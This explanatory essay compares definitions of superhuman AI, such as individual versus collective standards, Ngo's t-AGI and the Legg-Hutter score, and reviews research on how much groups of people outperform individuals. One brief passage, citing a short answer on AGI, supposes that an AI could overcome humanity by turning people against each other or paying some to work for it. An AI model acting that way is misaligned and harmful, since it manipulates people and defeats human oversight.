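# Whether an AI system could be more capable than several billion people, and why less capable systems could still cause serious harm

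## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people otherwise do by thinking, such as translating a letter or finding the fault in a computer program. Since at least the 1960s, mathematicians, philosophers and engineers have asked whether such software could come to do that work far better than people, and what would happen to people if it did. They often compare the software with a single person. But people usually build bridges and fight epidemics in large groups, using tools and knowledge that earlier groups left them.

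Even if one machine could outperform the cleverest person alive, it might not outperform eight billion people together. An AI researcher raises this objection in VentureBeat's *have we reached peak human*. The researcher expects AI to overtake every individual before long, but adds that groups can be smarter than their members, and that humanity has more than eight billion members to draw on. (The researcher builds software that links people into such groups, and hopes it will keep humanity competitive with AI.) *Superintelligence FAQ*, a 2016 introduction for lay readers, puts the objection more bluntly. Human civilisation is dangerous to lions, but a pack of lions will tear apart a single human who has nothing to build with, and a single machine among people might do no better. The FAQ replies that the machine, unlike the human among lions, would have all of human civilisation and technology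 around it to exploit.

People on both sides of this exchange tend to run three claims together:

- An AI could exceed any individual person.
- An AI could exceed humanity as a whole, meaning everything that people can do by working together.
- An AI would be dangerous only if it exceeded humanity as a whole.

Exceeding humanity implies exceeding every individual, because a group can always hand a task to its best member. But exceeding every individual does not imply exceeding the group, since the fastest bricklayer in a country does not lay more bricks than all the others combined. The claim about danger ties a comparison of abilities to a prediction about harm, and a person can reject it whatever they think of the comparison. *How can an AGI be smarter than all of humanity?*, a short answer to the objection about numbers, gives reasons why an AI might exceed humanity, then adds that it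 might not need to, because humanity is not unified and an AI could turn people against each other or pay some of them to work for it. Harm on a smaller scale may require even less, since a drunk driver can kill a family without outperforming anyone.

### Capability, AGI and superintelligence

Capability means how well a system achieves set goals across a range of tasks, regardless of what happens inside it. A pocket calculator is highly capable at long division whether or not it understands numbers. The same is true of much more capable machines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined superintelligence in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* in a way that left open whether such a machine would be conscious.

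*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by researchers at the AI company Google DeepMind, uses the Legg-Hutter score as a formal reference point for capability. The score is a system's average performance over all computable tasks (roughly, every task that a computer could in principle simulate), with simpler tasks counting for more. Nobody can run the test, because there are infinitely many such tasks. The score is useful because it represents capability as a continuous scale, on which "about as capable as a person" and "far more capable" are regions without sharp boundaries.

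Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* gives two reasons why "human level" is an awkward phrase. People differ enormously in how well they do any given task, so there is no single human level to reach. Actual systems are also uneven, and a machine may be far above people at some tasks and well below them at others.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means an AI roughly as capable as one person across most cognitive tasks. An everyday comparison is a good office temp, who can do the invoices on Monday, draft letters on Tuesday and learn the new booking system on Wednesday. Genewein and colleagues set the bar at the median person. Keep the Future Human reserves "full" AGI for a system that matches or exceeds top experts in essentially everything, which no person has ever done. The lower bar suits the question about numbers better because it leaves open how an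 AGI compares with groups of people, while the higher bar partly settles that comparison by definition.

A superintelligence (often called ASI, for artificial superintelligence) is an AI far more capable than people across nearly all cognitive tasks. A chess program on an ordinary phone beats every human player, but it isn't a superintelligence because it only plays chess. A superintelligence would have a similar margin over people in law, engineering and almost everything else they use their minds for.

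Genewein and colleagues judge that AI in late 2026 is already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to be AGI. It has produced a proof that the equations of fluid flow, in a version with an outside force, can break down in finite time, and it can translate a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. It has also found, confirmed and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system.

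### Instances, agents and effective compute

Many copies of an AI model can run at once, whereas a person is only one worker. Each running copy is called an instance. If two neighbours ask the same chatbot for gardening advice on the same evening, each is in effect using a separate instance. Operators can copy an instance's memory along with its program, so unlike a new employee, a copy need not start from nothing. Genewein and colleagues allow that a single superintelligence might consist of millions of instances working in parallel, which makes it unclear what the objection means by "one machine".

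An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal through a series of steps, using tools and reacting to what it finds. A plain chatbot will list trains to Vienna if a user asks about them, whereas an agent would also compare the fares, buy the ticket and put the journey in the calendar.

How many instances can run and how capable a model developers can train both depend on computing power, or "compute". Effective compute is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. For example, an algorithm that needs half as much computation for the same result doubles effective compute. Genewein and colleagues estimate the yearly growth of effective compute by multiplying three growth factors: 1.5 for computing power per dollar, 2.5 for spending on hardware and 3 for the efficiency of algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10.

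If effective compute grew tenfold every year for ten years, it would increase by a factor of ten billion. For every instance of a model that can run today, ten billion could then run, which is more than the number of people alive. This is more a calculation than a forecast, because each factor is uncertain and the uncertainties compound. More advanced models may also need much more compute per instance, which would reduce the number that could run.

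### The individual standard and the collective standard

The subject involves two standards of capability. An AI meets the individual standard for a task if it outperforms the best single person, and the collective standard if it outperforms the best that a large, well-organised group of people could do.

Chip design shows how much the individual and collective standards can differ. Bostrom noted that it took about 400 engineers to produce a new computer chip in 1998. An AI that could do each engineer's job better than that engineer would far exceed the individual standard. To meet the collective standard, it would have to produce a better chip than the 400 engineers produce together when they divide the work and check one another's results.

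Crowds don't help with some tasks. Bostrom points out that nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community", which is one of his reasons for denying that companies and scientific communities are superintelligences. The other is that they are not intellects. Genewein and colleagues account for such tasks by defining the human collective's performance as the best that a large, well-coordinated group, recruited from the entire human population, could hypothetically achieve, whether through its best member or through a group of the ideal size. The two standards therefore give the same result where crowds are useless. The collective standard is also easier or harder to meet depending on how large a group one imagines and how long it has to work.

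Definitions of superintelligence differ in whether they compare the system with individual humans or with groups. *Superintelligence FAQ* defines it as a mind much more intelligent than any human. Genewein and colleagues require it to exceed large groups of experts on virtually all tasks, and *Keep the Future Human* requires it to outperform collective human expertise. Two forecasters who both expect "superintelligence" by a given year may therefore be predicting very different things.

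### From Good to Bostrom

An early and much-quoted definition uses the individual standard. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the mathematician Irving John Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could presumably do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make. He supported building one, and opened the paper by declaring that human survival depends on doing so early.

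Good gives little attention in this inference to the difference between a designer and a design team. If a new chip takes 400 engineers to design, a machine that surpasses each of them individually will not necessarily design a better one. Good's conclusion might still hold, for instance if many copies of the machine could run at once, but it needs an argument that his definition does not provide.

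In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) compared the computing power of machines with that of all human brains combined. He estimated that one brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, based on 100 billion neurons, 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second in each connection. Ten billion brains would perform 2 × 10^26, which he called "one Human Race capability". He expected that $1,000 would buy this much computing power by about 2049. In *A singularity q + a*, Kurzweil (2005) predicted that the nonbiological intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005.

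This is mainly a comparison of hardware, although it sounds like the collective standard. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* records that the billionfold figure in Kurzweil's book of the same year refers to the total computing capacity that people produce each year. Kurzweil said in 2001 that matching the computing power of "villages and nations of human brains" would not automatically produce human levels of capability, because the software matters as well. Multiplying one brain by ten billion also treats humanity as ten billion people who never speak to each other, so it leaves out whatever they gain by cooperating or lose by getting in each other's way.

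Bostrom returned to the subject in the 2014 book *Superintelligence* and distinguished three forms it could take.

A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but several orders of magnitude faster. At ten thousand times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.

Bostrom defines a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many very general fields, vastly exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. He imagines a planet with Earth's technology and a million times its population. If one person in ten billion is as gifted as Newton or Einstein, about 700,000 people of that ability would be alive there at once. Bostrom counts firms, academic communities and even humankind as existing cognitive systems, so a collective superintelligence must vastly outperform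 all of these.

A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in a qualitative sense. Bostrom suggests its intelligence would be at least as far above human intelligence as human intelligence is above that of elephants or chimpanzees.

*Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for a reading group on the book, illustrates the three forms of superintelligence with a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. Bostrom thought that any of the three forms could eventually build the other two, so they could all accomplish the same things in the long run, but that they would differ in what they could do directly. According to the notes, collective superintelligence does best on work that people can divide and do in parallel, while speed superintelligence has the advantage when each step must wait for the one before.

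The writer of the notes is unsure whether collective intelligence should be listed as a separate kind of improvement, since it looks more like a way of being faster or better. The writer also asks how much more intelligent human systems become as they add people, but found little beyond studies of how productivity varies with the size of teams and cities and with scientific collaboration.

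## How much more a group of people can do than one person

How much people gain by working together depends on how the task combines their efforts. The psychologist Ivan Steiner classified tasks this way in 1972, and *Kill Chaos with Kindness* (2022), a study of personality in teams, summarises three of his types. In an additive task, such as a tug of war, the result is the sum of everyone's contributions. In a disjunctive task, such as proving a theorem, the group does as well as its best member. In a conjunctive task, such as running an assembly line, the group does only as well as its worst member. Adding a thousand people would help greatly in a tug of war but would probably slow down an assembly line, because at least one of them is likely to be slower than anyone already there.

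### How groups gain

The most obvious advantage of a group is that it can divide the work. Ten therapists can see ten times as many patients as one, an example from AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, a survey of how groups outperform individuals. Groups gain more by specialising, because nobody has time to learn everything. A hospital can treat many more kinds of illness than any of its doctors, and making even an ordinary pencil takes more skills than one person could easily learn. Members also save time by teaching each other methods that each would otherwise have to work out alone.

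A larger group is also more likely to include somebody exceptional. Suppose ability at some task follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, in which about two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average. The best of 1,000 people would be about 3.2 standard deviations above average, and the best of 8 billion about 6.4. The second group is eight million times larger, but its best member is only twice as far above average.

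Abilities may depart from the bell curve at the extremes, as height does. If men average 171 cm with a standard deviation of 7 cm, the tallest of four billion men should be about 215 cm, but Robert Wadlow, who died in 1940, was 272 cm. The best person in the world at a given task may likewise be further above average than we would calculate from a bell curve.

When people estimate a quantity, averaging their guesses can cancel out errors. AI Impacts describes a 1924 experiment by Kate Gordon in which the average of a group's guesses at an object's weight was more accurate than individual guesses, and larger groups did better than smaller ones. If the errors are random and independent, the typical error of the average falls as 1/√n, where n is the number of people. For example, if people each misjudge a pumpkin's weight by about 10 kg, some too high and some too low, the average of 100 guesses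 would typically be wrong by about 1 kg, and the average of 10,000 guesses by about 100 g.

Averaging does not remove an error that everyone shares. If the pumpkin is hollower than it looks, and people guess 5 kg too high on average, the crowd's answer will stay about 5 kg too high even if all of humanity guesses. Adding people can even make a crowd less accurate. PsyPost's *Smaller groups exhibit more accurate decision making* reports Princeton research on decisions where information comes from several sources, in which accuracy peaked in a small crowd and fell as more people joined.

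### What working together costs

Coordination cost is the time and effort that members of a group spend communicating, checking and waiting instead of working. It can grow faster than the group, because n people form n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs. Ten people form 45 pairs, and 1,000 people form 499,500. If everyone in an office of ten had to talk to each colleague for five minutes a week, each person would spend 45 minutes a week talking. In an office of 1,000, each person would spend about 83 hours.

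Large organisations avoid this with a hierarchy. If everyone except the head has one manager, 1,000 people need only 999 links. But a question from one department to another may then have to go up through several managers and down through several more, any of whom may delay or garble it.

Groups have other weaknesses too. Two researchers may spend years on the same problem without knowing about each other. Members may also go along with whoever sounds surest. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which confident people dominated discussions and overconfident pairs were especially prone to making more errors together. Conformity also makes averaging a group's guesses less useful, because people who copy each other share the same errors.

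Members may also want different things. A sales team may promise delivery dates that the engineers don't want to meet. A commenter on the AI Impacts survey observes that companies often persist for years in mistakes that outsiders can see, and that a company's share price often rises as soon as it fires its chief executive. The commenter concludes that companies are not superintelligences, because people can often see a better course of action than the one a company takes.

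Even two people lose some efficiency when they have to coordinate. *The cost of coordination can exceed the benefit of collaboration* (2020) reports an experiment in which pairs became much slower when they moved from training to the test, whatever training they had received. Pairing someone who had general training with someone trained for the specific task reduced this loss, and these mixed pairs outperformed both individuals and pairs with general training alone. On most of the tasks, however, pairs were not consistently more accurate than individuals.

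### Experiments with small groups

In 1932 the psychologist Marjorie Shaw published an experiment that social scientists still cited decades later as evidence that groups solve problems better than individuals. She split a social psychology class into five groups of four and 21 students who worked alone, and gave everyone the same three puzzles. In one puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a two-person boat without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries.

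The groups succeeded in 8 of 15 attempts (53%) and the individuals in 5 of 63 (8%). Shaw attributed the difference to how group members interacted, and she had some evidence that they caught each other's mistakes. According to AI Impacts, on two later problems that nobody solved, most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and they were usually rejected by someone other than the person who made them.

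Lorge and Solomon (1955), in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, showed that much of the advantage could have arisen without interaction. If one person has probability p of solving a puzzle alone, a group of k people has probability 1 − (1 − p)^k of including at least one person who can. Three of the 21 individuals (14%) solved Shaw's first puzzle. The formula predicts that 46% of groups of four would solve it, and three of the five groups (60%) did. For the third puzzle, the formula predicts 33%, and 40% of the groups solved it.

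The formula fails on the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, which three of the five groups solved but none of the individuals did. Lorge and Solomon therefore proposed a second model, in which a puzzle has two stages that different members can solve, so a group can solve a puzzle that none of its members could solve alone. With plausible guesses for how many people can solve each stage, the model predicts success rates of 61% and 42% on the first and third puzzles. But they chose those guesses to fit the results, and five groups are too few to show how much of the groups' advantage came from ability and how much from discussion.

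Later experiments found that the gains from adding people can run out quickly. In 1952 Donald Taylor and William Faust had individuals, pairs and groups of four play a version of Twenty Questions, in which players identify an object by asking yes-or-no questions. The groups did better than individuals, but AI Impacts reports that groups of four did no better than pairs.

*Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006) set a harder test by comparing each group with the best of the same number of people working alone. Participants had to match ten letters to ten numbers by proposing equations and learning the answers. Groups of three, four and five needed fewer attempts than the best individual, but groups of five did no better than groups of three. Scientific American reported that there were 760 participants and that pairs did no better than two people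 working separately.

Most such experiments use one kind of task, so it is hard to know how far their results generalise. In *The Task Space*, Hu, Whiting and colleagues (2026) used 20 tasks, each at three levels of difficulty, and randomly assigned 1,231 people to work alone or in groups of three or six. They compared each group with the same number of people who had worked alone. The groups beat a randomly chosen one of these individuals on 19 of the 20 tasks, but beat the best of them on only 5. Depending on the task and conditions, the groups' performance ranged from three times worse than the best individual's to 60% better.

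Groups did best when members could easily check whether an answer was right. They beat the best individual at making words out of letters, where anyone can see that a suggested word is valid, but not at writing advertisements, because nobody could be sure which advertisement would work and the groups spent their time arguing about it. In Knowledge at Wharton's *When do teams outperform individuals*, Hu says that pooling different perspectives on ambiguous problems is inefficient and can lead to conflict, although people often expect it to make groups best at such problems.

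A group can also outperform its best member and still waste most of its members' time. When Hu and colleagues asked people to think of ways to sort food into categories, groups produced 1.6 times as many ideas as the best individual. If every member had matched that individual, a group of three would have produced three times as many ideas, and a group of six would have produced six times as many.

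Harder tasks sometimes favour groups. In *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021) found that groups were more efficient than the most efficient individual on complex tasks but not on simple ones. Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern when people assigned students to rooms. The groups' advantage over an average individual grew with the number of students, rooms and rules. In the game Whac-a-Mole, however, groups did worse relative to individuals as the game got harder.

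### Whether some groups are smarter than others

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which is why psychologists speak of general intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) asked whether the same is true of groups. They gave 192 groups of two to five people a range of tasks, including visual puzzles, brainstorming and moral judgments. In each of their two studies, a single statistical factor accounted for more than 40% of the variation in the groups' scores.

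This "c factor" correlated only weakly with the members' average intelligence (0.15) and with the intelligence of the most intelligent member (0.19), where 1 is a perfect correlation. Groups scored higher when their members took turns speaking more equally and were better at reading emotions from pictures of eyes.

Other researchers have struggled to reproduce the result. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (*g versus c*, 2021) reviewed the attempts and found that all those involving Woolley or her co-authors had succeeded, while all the independent ones had partly or completely failed. Riedl, Kim and colleagues (*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, 2021) combined 22 studies of 1,356 groups and reported strong support for the factor. But the team included Woolley, and Rowe, Hattie and Munro (*High-performing teams*, 2024) object that it pooled only its own studies. In their own experiment,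 which had only 29 groups, Rowe and colleagues found two factors that resembled two established kinds of individual intelligence.

Whether a general c factor exists is therefore still in doubt. If it does, humanity might become more capable by changing how people work together, without anyone becoming cleverer. But Woolley and colleagues compared groups with other groups, so their result does not show how much better a group is than one person.

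### Software and research teams

Laboratory groups are small and usually work together for a few hours at most, whereas software projects can involve hundreds of people over many years and keep detailed records of who did what. The engineer Frederick Brooks, who managed a large project at IBM, concluded in 1975 that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016) links this claim, known as Brooks's law, to the Ringelmann effect, in which people tend to become less productive as their group grows. It notes that researchers attribute Brooks's law to the increasing effort needed to coordinate more people.

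*Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net* (2019) describes a study of 58 open-source projects with more than 30,000 developers in total. Output per developer fell as teams grew, and the strength of this effect was related to how much more often developers edited the same code. A later study of a much larger set of projects, described in *Oops!... I did it again* (2025), also found lower output per person in larger teams.

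*Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024), however, cites a study in which doubling a team more than doubled its output, although this effect weakened once the team had more than ten members. Difficult projects may also attract larger teams, in which case the difficulty, rather than the size, would slow people down. A larger team can also produce more overall even if each person produces less. If 100 developers each work at 60% of the pace they could manage alone, they produce as much as 60 developers working at full pace.

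*Research groups*, a 2015 analysis of the size and output of scientific laboratories, found that larger groups published more papers, but that doubling a group's size less than doubled its output. One possible reason is that members of larger groups spend more of their time coordinating. Another is that each laboratory has only one head, who may contribute far more than any other member.

Results vary across the wider literature. *Economies of scale and scope in publicly funded biomedical and health research* reviewed 51 papers, of which 42 reached either a single overall conclusion or no conclusion. Of those 42, 15 found that larger units were more productive for their size, nine found that they were less productive, and seven found that size made no difference. The units ranged from individual researchers to whole universities, which may explain some of the disagreement.

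Researchers also disagree about whether large teams do a different kind of science. *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017) analyzed more than 50 million teams and concluded that small teams tend to introduce new ideas while large teams develop existing ones. It based this on citations, counting a paper as disruptive if later papers cited it without also citing the work it built on.

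*Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (2026) argues that small teams' advantage in scientific papers is largely an artifact of this measure, and points out that large teams have made many recent breakthroughs. In *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) defend the original finding. They reply that the alternative measure wrongly counts development as disruption, and that large teams still do more developmental work after adjusting for the length of papers' reference lists. The dispute matters for the collective standard because, if the original finding is right, a larger team may be a weaker opponent for an AI trying to find a new idea.

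### Eight billion people

Eight billion people have never all worked together, so nobody has measured what they could do. Walmart, the world's largest private employer, has about two million staff, or roughly one in 4,000 of the world's people. A hierarchy that included everyone, with ten people reporting to each manager, would need about ten layers of managers.

How much more eight billion people can do than one person depends on the task. Sometimes it is much less than eight billion times as much, since only a few surgeons can operate on a patient at once. But working together can also make the difference greater than that, because eight billion people living in complete isolation might never produce a pencil.

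In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, Petter Holme cites diminishing returns in academic science as a sign that collective intelligence "doesn't really scale". Science may also have slowed because researchers made the easier discoveries first, so the example does not show how much of the slowdown is due to the size of the group. More broadly, Holme suggests that humanity also has mechanisms of collective stupidity, and that these may now roughly cancel out its collective intelligence.

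People coordinate across the whole world, but only loosely. A pencil maker can buy graphite without ever meeting the miners, and a chemist in Lagos can use a method that somebody published in Osaka. Nobody assigns jobs to all eight billion people, and many of them work against each other, as rival companies and armies do. For most tasks, then, an AI would only have to beat the few dozen or few thousand people who work on the task together, using the tools and knowledge that everyone else has given them.

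## What "more capable than several billion people" can mean

Whether an AI meets the collective standard can depend on how many people it must beat, how long they may work, what tools they may use and how many tasks count. Researchers have made different choices about these details.

### Definitions based on numbers and time

The AI researcher Richard Ngo defines a "t-AGI" by giving human experts a time limit, t. In most kinds of mental work, the system must do better than most of the experts can within that limit. A one-second AGI would beat experts at recognising objects in pictures, a one-hour AGI at sitting exams, and a one-month AGI at writing large pieces of software. Ngo thinks a one-year AGI would have to beat experts at almost everything, because people can nearly always break longer projects into smaller ones.

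Ngo extends the definition to groups by adding the number of people, n. A (t, n)-AGI beats any group of n people who work together on a task for time t. He typically uses "superintelligence" to mean a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which would beat all of humanity working together for a year. The definition does not limit how long the AI may take or how many copies of it may run. Ngo expects this to matter little, because an AI that can do a task at all will almost always need only a tiny share of the world's computing power.

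Eight billion people could not in practice spend a year on one task, so anyone who applies this definition has to imagine how well those people would organise themselves. Tasks that take people equally long may also differ greatly in difficulty for an AI. An expert might need a month to summarise a shelf of novels and a month to design a new kind of laser sensor, but AI systems might be able to write the summary years before they can design the sensor.

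Genewein and colleagues compare AI with a smaller group and give that group more time. Their ASI must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology and textbooks of 2010. It must also work at least about ten times faster, finishing in a year or less. The group is about the size of a specialised research field or a large corporation, and the AI must beat such groups on virtually all tasks.

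If the group has 30,000 members, it puts in 300,000 years of work. Ngo's eight billion people put in eight billion years, or about 27,000 times as much. But an AI that met Ngo's definition would not automatically meet the other one. Some problems take a long series of steps, each depending on the one before, and 30,000 people working for ten years might get further on them than eight billion people working for one.

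Neither comparison is practical to run. A single ten-year trial with 30,000 experts, at $100,000 per expert per year, would cost $30 billion. Genewein and colleagues accept that their definition is impractical as a test, and that people might therefore fail to recognise an ASI if they had one.

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) proposes a standard that is easier to measure. Testers would sort tasks into families and compare the AI's average score in each family with that of a team of experts. The AI wins a family if its lead is at least twice the lead's standard error, which indicates how much the lead might vary by chance. To reach the top level of the scale, the AI must win every family and show that it keeps improving itself.

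This rule tests whether a lead is real, not whether it is large. Suppose the AI leads by one point on average, and the lead varies across tasks with a standard deviation of eight points. With 16 tasks, the standard error is 8/√16 = 2 points, so the lead is 0.5 standard errors and the AI does not win. With 400 tasks, the standard error is 0.4 points, so the same lead is 2.5 standard errors and the AI wins.

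Genewein and colleagues also describe a stricter definition, "human obsolescence", which an AI would meet if it performed virtually as well alone as it did with a large group of people. Because the people could always ignore the AI and do the work themselves, an AI that gains almost nothing from their help must be about as good as they are or better. Genewein and colleagues decided against this definition partly because it might be much harder to meet. They also thought the name could mislead, since people would still have to direct such an AI towards results they find worthwhile.

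### Definitions based on individuals and sums

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, proposed a scale called "Levels of AGI", which rates performance and generality separately. A "Competent" system performs at least as well as the median adult who has the relevant skill, an "Expert" system matches the top 10%, and an "Exceptional" system matches the top 1%. At each level, a system is narrow if it reaches that level only on a limited set of tasks, and general if it does so on most cognitive tasks.

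A system at the highest level, "Superhuman", outperforms 100% of humans. Because percentiles rank individuals, this means it outperforms each person separately, not necessarily humanity as a group. A system that narrowly beats the best person in the world is already at the top of the scale, so the scale cannot be used to compare such a system with a team.

The entrepreneur Elon Musk compares AI with all humans together. Fortune (2026) quotes him as confident that by 2030 "AI will exceed the intelligence of all humans combined". Bersin's *Elon Musk Believes AI Will Exceed Human Intelligence In Five Years* quotes an interview in which Musk also spoke of the "sum of human intelligence" and said that AI would do everything better than humans, except perhaps being human.

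Musk does not say how to add up intelligence. IQ scores can't be added. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) points out that an IQ only shows how a person compares with a larger group, and two people with an IQ of 100 do not have a combined IQ of 200. Kurzweil adds up the computing power of all human brains, which gives a number but leaves out software and cooperation. There is therefore no agreed way to test Musk's prediction.

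| Definition | Whom the AI must match or beat | Their time and tools | Range of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ngo | Any group of 8 billion people | One year, tools not specified | Most cognitive tasks |
| Genewein and colleagues, main definition | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts | Ten years, technology of 2010 | Virtually all |
| Genewein and colleagues, stricter alternative | A large group working with the same AI | Time not specified, tools include the AI itself | General |
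| Morris and colleagues, top level | Each skilled adult separately | Not specified | Most cognitive tasks, if general |
| Musk | "All humans combined" | Not specified | Not specified |

### The Legg-Hutter score

Legg and Hutter wanted a measure of intelligence that did not depend on comparisons with people. They describe every task as an exchange in which an agent acts and an environment responds with an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins each round and rewards the agent for guessing how many land heads. An agent that always guesses "one" will be right half the time.

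The score adds up how well an agent does in every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, Υ(π) is its score, and the sum runs over all environments μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so an environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10.

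Suppose there were only two environments, a simple one of 3 bits and a more complex one of 5 bits. Their weights would be 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that got half the possible reward in the simple environment and nothing in the complex one would score 1/16. An agent that got all the possible reward in the complex environment and nothing in the simple one would score only 1/32.

*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) contrasts this continuous score with the Turing test, a pass-or-fail test of whether people mistake a machine for a human. Because the score is continuous, the formula doesn't mark the point at which an agent overtakes a person or a civilisation. Finding that point would require the score of a person or a civilisation, which nobody can work out because no program can calculate K for every environment. Legg and Hutter did not know how well people would do,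 but suggested that people might not score much higher than some existing algorithms.

The formula does at least let us state the collective standard exactly. Legg and Hutter let anything count as an agent, even a person pressing buttons on a keyboard, so eight billion people who jointly decide which buttons to press could count as one too. An AI would exceed humanity if it scored higher than that joint agent. This is different from exceeding the sum of people's individual scores. No agent can score more than 1, so if the average person scored even one millionth, the sum would be 8,000 and no machine could exceed it.

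A higher score would still not guarantee that the AI was better at the tasks people care about. Two agents can have similar scores and very different strengths. Designing a vaccine is far more complex than guessing coin tosses, so it would have far less weight in the score. One remedy Genewein and colleagues mention is to count only tasks of present or future human interest. Somebody would then have to choose the tasks, and that choice could determine the result.

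### Chess engines, corporations and copies

*Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces a version of the "Levels of AGI" table that lists the chess engine Stockfish as "Superhuman", but only as a narrow system. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, would have a very low Legg-Hutter score. Legg and Hutter expect it to score below a very basic program that only records which actions have brought rewards. They point out that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be formidable, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

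A chess engine is too narrow to be a superintelligence, but it might meet the collective standard for chess alone. Even there, the answer depends on what tools the people may use. Eight billion people without computers would surely lose to Stockfish, but if they had computers and a year to prepare, they could write their own engine or download a copy of Stockfish.

A corporation can do many things that no individual can, but the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky denies that corporations are superintelligences. He uses the concept of instrumental efficiency, set out in Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*. An agent is instrumentally efficient, relative to certain people, if they can never find a better way for it to reach its goals. A modern chess program is efficient relative to an ordinary grandmaster, so if it makes a move that looks like a mistake, the grandmaster should assume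 the move is good.

Corporations are not efficient in this sense, because outsiders can often see their mistakes. A customer cannot get the best nuclear power plant imaginable just by paying a company to design it. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* adds that companies often seem to be worse strategists than their own chief executives.

AI Impacts replied that efficiency is relative. A company may be less efficient than a market, which combines the knowledge of many more people, but still be more efficient than something else. AI Impacts agreed that superintelligence could be much more dangerous than today's corporations, but argued that corporations are still worth studying because people have long tried to set limits in advance on powerful organisations that act on their own.

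Yudkowsky's argument shows that corporations fall well short of what a superintelligence might do, but an inefficient corporation can still outperform individuals. Outsiders can spot plenty of mistakes at an aircraft manufacturer, for example, but none of them could build an airliner alone. A corporation fails the collective standard because it is itself a group of people, and the best group humanity could assemble, with the same tools, must be at least as capable. AISafety.info, a site that introduces readers to AI risk, similarly concludes that corporations come closest to Bostrom's collective form of superintelligence but fall short of it.

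Suppose next that a billion copies of an AI were each about as capable as an average person. On the scale of Morris and colleagues, each copy would be a "Competent AGI", far below "Superhuman". But Genewein and colleagues allow many copies to count as one system, so the billion copies might together be an ASI. Ngo's definition also allows any number of copies. If Musk's sum is a headcount, a billion copies would fall short of eight billion people unless each did the work of more than eight.

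The meaning depends on whether a definition rates each copy of an AI system or all of them together. Whether the copies could work together well enough to outperform humanity is a separate question. Genewein and colleagues, who project rapid growth in the number of copies, find it hard to deny that billions of copies running far faster than people would amount to an ASI, even if each were at human level.

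### When people use AI too

People become more capable as their tools improve, which raises the level an AI must reach to surpass them. Genewein and colleagues describe an extreme case in which people could match an ASI at any task by first building an ASI and then giving it the task.

Ngo's definition does not specify which tools the eight billion people have. If they may use the AI they are being compared with, it can never beat them, because they can hand it the task and get the same result. If they may use only older AI, the newer system's lead depends on how much older that AI is. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people the same tools as the AI when measuring human performance. This fairly tests the AI's own contribution when the tool is a calculator or a search engine, but not when the tool is another copy of the AI.

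Genewein and colleagues chose the technology of 2010 to keep the standard fixed. Their imagined experts have computers and the internet, but ten years would not be enough for them to build an ASI first. However, this standard gradually becomes outdated. An AI that beats 30,000 experts using 2010 technology could still lose to the same number using 2026 technology, which includes AI systems. Meeting this definition would therefore not show that an AI exceeds humanity as it is now.

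The "human obsolescence" definition deals with the problem by giving people the AI itself and testing whether they can add anything. A strong chess program probably meets this standard at chess, since a grandmaster who overrules it will usually choose a worse move. The standard is close to Yudkowsky's idea of efficiency, which an AI also meets when people can no longer suggest improvements.

### The mathematical results of 2026

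Nobody can assemble the groups described in these definitions, but famous unsolved problems are a rough substitute, because many experts have already tried and failed to solve them. In 2026, AI solved some such problems.

Mathematicians had studied for decades whether the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time. AI proved that they can in the version with an outside force. AI also proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which says roughly that quantum computers can be vastly faster than ordinary ones only on problems with a special structure. Genewein and colleagues note that this proof is in a form that Lean, a program for checking proofs, can verify.

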